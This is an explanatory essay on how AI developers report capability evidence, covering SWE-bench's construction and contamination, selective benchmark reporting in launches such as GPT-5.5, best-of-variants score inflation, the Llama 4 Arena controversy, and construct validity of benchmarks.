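# How AI developers should report what their models can do: benchmark scores and other capability evidence

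## What benchmark scores and capability evidence are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually include a table of benchmark scores when they announce a model, and many readers take those scores as proof of what the model can do. To judge whether they should, we first need to know what a score is. The programming benchmark SWE-bench is a convenient example because its tasks, answers and much of its history are public.

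### From a bug report to a percentage

Django is a free software toolkit that programmers use to build websites. It checks every new username against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse told Django's developers that the check would also accept a username with an invisible line break at the end. This happened because the pattern ends in a dollar sign, which in Python allows a line break at the end of a text. Grosse suggested new markers for both ends of the pattern and called the change trivial. The developers found that the opening marker already worked, so they replaced only the closing one, changing one line in each of two places.

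Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned repairs like this one into test items for *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each repair and kept only the items in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. The username bug is one of them, labeled django-11099.

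The model receives the text of the bug report and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It has to find the faulty code and return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The average codebase in the benchmark has about 438,000 lines. Most models now work as agents: they run a command, read the output, decide what to do next, and repeat. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a language model describe a good attempt at django-11099. The agent should locate the two faulty patterns, run a test to confirm that a username with a line break gets through, change only those patterns, and then rerun Django's tests.

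The grade depends only on whether the model's patch passes two sets of hidden tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For this item, they check that Django now rejects the line break. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the repair and must still pass after it, which catches patches that break something else. The patch must pass every test in both sets, so one that fixes the bug but fails a pass-to-pass test scores zero, the same as no patch.

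The benchmark score is the average of these passes and failures. In the notation of Johnson and Helm, slightly simplified, it is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

where M is the number of items and each p is the chance that the system passes that item. It is a chance because the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers released a selection of 500 items, SWE-bench Verified, after 93 software developers had screened the originals for unclear instructions and unfair tests. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of them in a single run, or 166 items out of 500.

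### The terms

The 33.2% is a result on 500 test items. A *capability* is what a model can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions beyond those items, such as repairing bugs in Python projects that no benchmark includes. Most people who look at a score want to know about the capability, and for them the score is one piece of *capability evidence*. Capability evidence is any result offered in support of a stated claim about what a model can do, along with the information a reader needs to judge that support. A test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

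A model that scores well on one kind of task may not score well on another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164.

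A benchmark tests a model together with its *harness*, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The harness can affect the score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-item version of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that in February 2026 the group improved its harness and test environments, changed its limits on how much text a model could process, and reran key models, whose scores rose significantly.

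*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Django-11099 is also an example of this. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the item's label. The model produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. It also kept the old opening marker, as Django's developers had done, although Grosse had not proposed keeping it. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the finished repair. OpenAI compares the situation to some students seeing an exam's questions and answers beforehand.

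A benchmark reaches *saturation* when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits. At that level, a system makes only about 13 errors per 10,000 digits, which leaves little room for good systems to differ.

The remaining terms describe who ran the test and where the result appears. A *first-party result* is one a developer produced and reported about its own model, such as OpenAI's 33.2% for GPT-4o. Developers put many such results in a *system card*, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. An *independent evaluation* is testing by an organization that the developer does not control and that decides for itself what to publish,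 such as the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on the company's own index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### Kinds of capability evidence

Benchmarks are popular largely because they are cheap. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, says AI providers see them as affordable and quick enough to run repeatedly while a model is in development. Benchmarks for agents are more expensive. Johnson and Helm estimate that each attempt at a task costs about $2 and that a full agent benchmark often costs more than $2,000. A developer that wants a record score can spend far more. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a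 reasoning benchmark.

The other kinds of evidence mostly cost people's time, and the entries for them below are rough.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How often a model passes a fixed set of tasks in a given harness, and how it compares with other models there | About $2 per attempt at an agent task; often over $2,000 for a full agent benchmark |
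| Graded real work | Whether experts would accept the model's output on jobs from their own field | Hours of expert time per task, to write it and to grade the answers |
| Controlled trial with human users | Whether people do a job better or faster with the model than without it | Weeks or months, with recruitment and pay for every participant |
| Field data | What people use the model for in ordinary conditions, and how it turns out | Low for a developer that already holds the usage records; high for anyone else |
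| Single verified achievement | That the model can do something at least once, such as prove an open theorem, though not how reliably | Anything from a few dollars of computing to a large project, plus the checking |
| Expert probing | What specialists can get out of the model when they try, including failures and dangers that no fixed test covers | Days or weeks of specialists' time |

These categories overlap somewhat. In one Artificial Analysis test, models build interactive 3D scenes and human graders rate the results, so the benchmark score depends on human judgement. Expert probing includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

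A model can also rank at the top of a benchmark index and still fall short of the standard a job requires. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Both results can be true because the index ranks models against one another, while the work tasks compare them with a fixed standard. Somebody deciding whether to hand over a job to a model needs the second comparison, which takes more resources to make. OpenAI, writing about its own expert-graded test, GDPval, calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

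### Who reads the numbers

Buyers use scores to choose a model, and they need the price next to the score. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, a difference that would decide the choice for many businesses. Investors look at the same scores for signs that a developer is keeping up with its rivals.

Journalists have to decide which of AI developers' claims to repeat. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and each company presented its own model as the best. In response, Rozier (2026) wrote *GPT-6, Fable 5.1*, a guide for French readers to reading benchmark scores without being misled by the marketing.

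Benchmark scores can help regulators determine which rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties when officials classify a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamentally important to that classification.

Developers' safety teams use benchmark scores to decide how much caution a model calls for. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk for acting autonomously. It worried that faulty test items made models look weaker than they were, which could lead a safety team to underestimate the risk. Buyers have the opposite worry, because an inflated score could lead them to pay for ability the model doesn't have.

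### A short history

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, but their modern form owes much to DARPA, the US military's research agency. For a meeting in March 1987, DARPA had Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN test their speech recognition systems on set lists of recorded sentences, with 100 for systems meant to understand any speaker and another 100 for systems trained on the speaker's voice. Under the rules in Pallett (1987), *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, a sentence counted as correct only if every word was right. Pallett also warned that heavy reuse of the sentences "constitutes training on test material". A conference abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, says that DARPA's common tests began as a guard against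 fraud and turned out to be a very good way for researchers to share what they learned. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts how a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate in 2012 on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and how three leading researchers later named that result as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Tests for language models are now introduced and replaced much faster. The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the items in 2023. By February 2026, the top score on the Verified version was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists many successors, including versions for other programming languages, for images and for longer jobs. GDPx followed in November 2026, with 206 tasks in fields from chip design to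 law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, present it as a better guide to the most valuable work.

### Replace, supplement or report better?

Developers can replace a test that is no longer informative. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it urged other developers to do the same and to report a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, for the time being. It had already found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. Developers could also replace scores altogether with expert-graded work, but each result would cost much more.

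Another response is to keep the scores and supplement them with other evidence. OpenAI argued for this in 2024, writing that tests built on a fixed dataset are inherently limited and that SWE-bench needed other evaluations alongside it.

The third is to publish the same scores with more information. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often say very little about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling behind a number. Marie observes that in the first week of September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would have looked like the best model for coding agents from the published scores alone, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the same week, put Fable 5.1 first with 70 points, and GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark both at about 67. The tests and harnesses may well account for the difference,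 but a reader who has only the headline scores cannot check.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can still be fixed. Quanta Magazine interviewed him about a new book on the subject in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). If he is right, discarding benchmarks would be a waste, and a developer announcing a new model has to decide whether to replace its benchmark scores, supplement them with other evidence, or report them better.

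## Why developers lead with benchmark scores

Most developers still report benchmark scores and put them first. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025, and found that 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) follows the usual order, with a table of nine benchmarks right after the opening description. Comments from early testers, tasks that OpenAI's staff gave the model and a new mathematical proof come later.

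### What a score does for a launch

Because benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout development, developers usually have scores before anyone starts writing the announcement.

Scores are also short enough to quote. "82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0" fits in a headline, while a tester's story from the same post takes a paragraph to tell. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, had spent days on a bug in a new app before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. Shipper then returned the code to its broken state to see whether a model could produce the same kind of rewrite. GPT-5.5 could, but GPT-5.4 could not. A programmer may learn more from this than from a percentage, but the story concerns a single app and leaves out how Anthropic's or Google's models would have done. The Terminal-Bench row lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5%, so a reader can rank the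 three models at a glance without knowing that the test consists of tasks on a computer's command line.

Developers also lead with benchmark scores because buyers use them. The Next Web (2026) describes companies that must decide which of many models to trust and find internal testing "expensive and slow". Published scores let them narrow a long list to two or three models before running their own tests. This is plausible, though the article has no figures on how many buyers do it. Once rivals publish their scores, a developer that leaves its own out also invites people to assume they were bad.

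Launches also follow one another quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 only a week before GPT-5.5, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 all joined its web development leaderboard between September 2 and 8, 2026. A controlled trial with human users takes weeks or months, so a rival could easily release a better model before the results arrive.

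### A year of launches

For their 2025 study, Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each announcement. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to know what developers tell the general public. The 11 developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, four Chinese companies and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

The announcements contained 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, a set of problems from an American mathematics contest called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. Someone comparing two launches may therefore find few tests in common.

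Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress and position themselves in the market. The counts alone don't establish this. The study covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and these need different tests. The 63.2% is also a share of benchmarks, not of mentions, so a test that one developer used once counts as much as AIME 2025. Most announcements did draw on a common core, with 74.5% including at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

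How developers describe the tests is better evidence. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have used it to show "Reasoning", which is at least defensible, since programming takes reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Differences between models can't explain why developers say the same test measures different things.

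Errors in a test don't seem to deter developers either. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It estimated that published research directly conflicted with about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions that year came after the review.

Developers had also fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they scored their own models, and OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend, because 52.8% of the 36 date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks in the study. But the data cover only one year of launches, and developers may prefer to promote their newest tests, in which case recent benchmarks would be overrepresented in any year.

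The study establishes that launches are hard to compare, and it makes the "narrative" interpretation plausible. Confirming that interpretation would require the scores that developers had but chose not to feature. The GPT-5.5 announcement allows a small test, because OpenAI put nine benchmarks at the top and a much longer set of tables at the bottom.

### Choosing the rows

The longer tables have 37 rows, and 24 of them include a figure for at least one rival. In eight of those 24, a rival beats every OpenAI model listed. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scores 58.6%. None of these eight rows appears in the table at the top, where an OpenAI model comes first in every row. If OpenAI had picked the rows at random, it would have avoided all eight only about 2% of the time. The main text mentions the SWE-Bench Pro result, but compares it only with "previous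 models".

This is a fairly mild form of selection, since the developer puts the losses at the end, where any reader can find them, instead of leaving them out. But a journalist on a deadline is likely to work from the top table.

The other 13 rows have no figures for rivals, which makes comparison difficult, as heise online noted of several of them. There can be a good reason for a gap. OpenAI says in a footnote that it omitted other developers' results on Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer service test, because they had adjusted the prompts. Differences in setup can change a score considerably. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 leads "among models with published scores" on BixBench, a biology test, but it doesn't name those models in the table.

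Three of the blank rows are for tests that OpenAI labels internal. One is "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a set of long programming jobs that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The other two cover investment banking models and hacking challenges. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also has its own benchmark, CursorBench.

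A developer has a good reason to keep a test private, because unpublished questions are much less likely to end up in a rival's training data. Expert-SWE may be an excellent test, but the announcement doesn't include its tasks, their number or the grading rule, and no outsider can run it on Claude or Gemini. A reader learns only that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on programming tasks OpenAI chose.

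### The best of ten equal models

A developer can also choose among models before it publishes anything. Suppose that it trains ten variants of a model and all ten are equally good, with a true score of 80%. Each test result is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about what chance produces on a 500-question benchmark at that level. Any single result is right on average. But the developer looks at all ten and announces the highest, which probably belongs to a variant that got lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

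expected overstatement = c × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws c is about 1.54, and 1.54 × 1.8 is about 2.8. On average the developer will announce 82.8% for a model whose true score is 80%, without having reported a single false number.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected overstatement, in points |
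|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.0 |

When a developer tests many variants of a model and reports only the best score, the first few extra variants account for most of the inflation. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.7 points on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. There is no sign that OpenAI got that lead this way, but inflation of 2.8 points would be enough to reverse a lead of that size.

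In practice the overstatement may be smaller, because when variants answer the same questions, some of the luck in their scores is the same. If the variants differ in quality, the top scorer also tends to be a better model, so part of the gain is real. A developer can remove the overstatement by testing the chosen variant again on new questions and announcing only the second result. A reader who sees only the winning score cannot correct for the overstatement, because the correction depends on how many variants the developer tested.

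### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

This kind of selection became a public controversy in 2025 at Chatbot Arena, a website later known as LMArena and now as Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for how strong each opponent was. Developers also test models there before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

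When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its launch message credited an Arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but the public got a different version. Within days, Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the scored model to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted both statements. When Arena tested the public version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

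Meta had technically disclosed what it did, since the word "experimental" was in both the message and the model's label. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But according to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The released model was still decent. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models in Epoch's index at the time.

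Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, then showed how much private testing had taken place. They collected a sample of the site's matchups from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in it to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, Google had 10, and the academic labs had none. A developer could test many variants in private and have the site publish a score only for the one it released.

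To measure how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers had a stake in the results because many of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting few matchups.

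Arena replied that several of the claims were wrong. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because four other models ranked between the two copies and a developer with both results could have kept the higher score.

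The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Arena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores varied. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new votes came in. Arena's figure is more believable as an estimate of luck alone, because Singh and colleagues let their simulated variants differ in real skill, so some of their gain comes from finding a better model.

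New votes take time to arrive, however, and people look at the scores at launch. Arena says it used to announce a model's score after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. So the votes that helped a developer choose a variant could also set its launch score. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address the central complaint, that developers could test dozens of variants without publishing the ones they didn't choose.

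Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Since September 18, 2025, it has put a "preliminary" tag on any model it tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a model's score shown on the site before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it.

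Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing the score of every variant and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test multiple variants, and Arena shares those results only with them. New votes cancel out a lucky score, but a developer can still use private tests to find the variant that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the most useful one at work.

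Arena also has a commercial interest in keeping developers happy, since its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). This doesn't show that Arena favors them, but it is a reason for its rules and data to be public.

### Would openness spread?

A launch table can be a good-faith account of what a model can do. Measuring a general-purpose model is hard, and because there is no agreed set of tests, a developer has to choose some. High scores also often reflect better models. Across the 37 rows of the GPT-5.5 tables, the new model beats GPT-5.4 in 33, ties in one and loses in three. OpenAI chose the tests, and some of the gains are tiny, but luck or selection alone would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4, but much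 weaker evidence that it can do a particular buyer's work.

If one developer published every score, even the bad ones, and the number of variants it had tried, its rivals might in theory follow. If buyers assumed that every blank cell hid a bad result, any developer with a decent score would want to fill the cell in. That only works if buyers notice the blanks and can tell the suspicious ones from those with an innocent explanation, like the Tau2-bench gap. If they look only at the ranking, openness puts a developer at a disadvantage. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test many variants in private while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

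There is little direct evidence. Developers do copy one another's choice of benchmarks, as the spread of Humanity's Last Exam shows. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it asked others to move to SWE-bench Pro, and by April its launch table included SWE-bench Pro figures for Anthropic's and Google's models. But OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who produced those figures, and sharing a test is a much smaller step than publishing one's failures. The clearest improvement in disclosure came at Arena, where the operator changed the rules after public criticism and could remove a model from the leaderboard if its developer broke them.

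## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. Its developer could announce that the model "solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified", that it "resolves most bug reports in our repositories", or that it "reasons well about software". The score is enough to establish the first claim, but the developer needs more evidence for the claim about repositories and much more for the claim about reasoning.

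### Three kinds of claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A *criterion* is something a tester can measure directly, such as a model's accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. A *construct* is an abstract quality that a tester can only infer, such as mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the developer measured, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same researchers, turns this into three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? Accuracy at arithmetic, for example, is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

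"Solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified" is a claim about performance on the test, which the developer has measured directly, so the developer mainly has to show that it ran and graded the test properly. But readers will probably assume that the model would do about as well on similar items, and that assumption needs some evidence that the test's 500 items are typical.

The claim "resolves most bug reports in our repositories" is also about something measurable, but SWE-bench didn't measure it. The direct test is to give the model a sample of bug reports from those repositories and have the maintainers judge its patches. If that costs too much, the developer can try to show that SWE-bench scores predict the result, by checking whether models with higher scores have also resolved more bugs there. This doesn't require a theory of what SWE-bench measures. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that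 if accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, people can use it as a predictor even while they disagree about what "mathematical reasoning" is.

The claim that a model "reasons well about software" does need such a theory. The developer has to say what it means by reasoning, test the parts of it, and show that scores agree with other measures of reasoning. It also has to rule out other explanations for high scores, such as the model having memorized common repairs.

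Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than other people, so a high score is decent evidence that a model can answer questions of this type. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist science questions in general. Nobody had compared GPQA scores with results on real graduate exams or checked whether the scores predict later performance. In 2024 Anthropic went further and presented GPQA as a test of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues could not tell whether the questions require reasoning or mostly specialist knowledge and memory.

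Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA, so later studies may have filled some of these gaps. If so, a developer that makes the broader claim should cite those studies. Salaudeen and colleagues don't suggest abandoning GPQA. A test that can't support a claim about general reasoning can still support a narrower claim, which may be all a buyer needs.

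### Writing the claim first

A developer can start from a claim and look for a suitable test, or start from a score and ask what it supports. Salaudeen and colleagues accept both approaches and say the second is increasingly common. The second is riskier, because a developer with a good score will be tempted to describe it as generously as possible. This may be why launch announcements have listed LiveCodeBench, a programming test, under "Reasoning" and "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

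Writing the claim down beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterward. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a statistical study of leaderboard scores, one of Zhu's advance predictions was that correcting for models' release dates would lower a certain figure by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. Without a threshold fixed in advance, it would have been easy to call 14.9 points a success.

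A claim needs to specify the model and its harness, the range of tasks, the conditions and the standard for success so that someone else can check it. For example, a developer might write, "Given a bug report, the code and one attempt of up to an hour, the model in our standard harness produces a patch that maintainers accept unchanged for at least 60% of bug reports in large private Python projects." The developer can then work out which test to run. SWE-bench Verified would be a poor choice because it uses public projects and grades patches with automated tests. A skeptic could refute the claim by showing that maintainers accept only 40% of the patches in a fair sample. It is hard to think of a result that would refute a vaguer claim, such as that the model "reasons well about software".

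The more harm a false claim could do, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues want strict conditions and independent replication for a claim about reasoning in medical triage, but would accept much less for one about puzzle games.

### From a score to a capability

Developers often present scores as direct measurements of ability. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that they are really inferences, because treating a score as evidence of a capability already assumes a theory of what being capable means. To get from "passed 80% of the items" to "can fix software bugs", a reader has to accept at least four premises:

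1. The items represent the ability.
2. Nothing else produced the score.
3. The test conditions resemble the conditions of use.
4. The scale means what the reader takes it to mean.

A benchmark's items can fail to represent the ability it is meant to measure. AIME, a mathematics contest, was the benchmark that developers cited most in their 2025 launches. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that results on such problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which are a known weakness. Broader abilities are harder to represent. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that claims to hold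 everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They argue that any benchmark is a finite collection made for a particular purpose, so it can't stand for something as open-ended as "language understanding".

Something other than the ability can also produce the score, such as contamination or a test that rewards a different skill. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, resembled the rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. A model may therefore do well on BBQ because it reasons well, whether or not it is biased. This leaves a serious gap, because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a commercial model.

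Test conditions can differ from use in ways that look trivial but affect scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. Most benchmarks use one fixed wording, while users phrase the same request in many ways. Llama 4's test conditions differed from use in a simpler way, since Meta released a different version from the one that earned the Arena score.

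Even if the other premises hold, readers can misunderstand the scale. Many people will take 80% to mean that the model has an 80% chance of fixing any given bug. That may be right, but the score is only an average. The model could also be certain to pass 400 of the items and certain to fail the other 100. Suppose the user can recognize a bad patch and ask for another one. If attempts are independent, a model with an 80% chance on every item will succeed within two attempts on

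1 − 0.2² = 96%

of the items. A model that always fails the same 100 items will stay at 80% however often it tries. The two models have the same score, but a company that can afford retries should much prefer the one with an even chance on every item.

### Construct validity and its types

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they wanted to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. They thought it naive to ask whether a test as a whole is valid, because people draw many inferences from one test, and some may be sound while others are not. A developer who calls a benchmark "validated" should therefore state which claim it has been validated for.

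The main types of validity correspond to different ways an inference can go wrong. The questions in the table follow Salaudeen and colleagues, and the examples apply those questions to a claim that a model can fix software bugs.

| Type | Question | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the ability? | A count of items by programming language, project size and kind of bug |
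| Criterion | Do scores match or predict an outcome people already trust? | Maintainers accept more patches from models with higher scores |
| Structural | Do the parts of the test match the parts of the ability? | Separate results for finding a fault and for repairing it |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | A similar ranking of models on a separate set of bug reports |
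| Discriminant | Can the test tell this ability from others? | A weaker match with rankings on a general knowledge quiz |
| External | Do results hold in other settings? | Similar success on private code |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | A record of faulty code in teams that chose a model by its score |

Researchers disagree about which of these types count as construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues include only the structural, convergent and discriminant types, while the psychologist Samuel Messick included all of them. The label matters less than whether anyone has gathered the evidence, and for many benchmarks nobody has published any.

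### What benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues measured how common this is. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew.

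Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the makers chose items purely because the data was easy to get. Only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real difference from luck.

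Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence for construct validity, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. About a third compared the benchmark with others of its type (35.2%), and similar shares compared it with human performance (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%).

The numbers are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That moderate disagreement could hardly make the 16.0% figure reassuring. The study also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including several that appear in launch tables.

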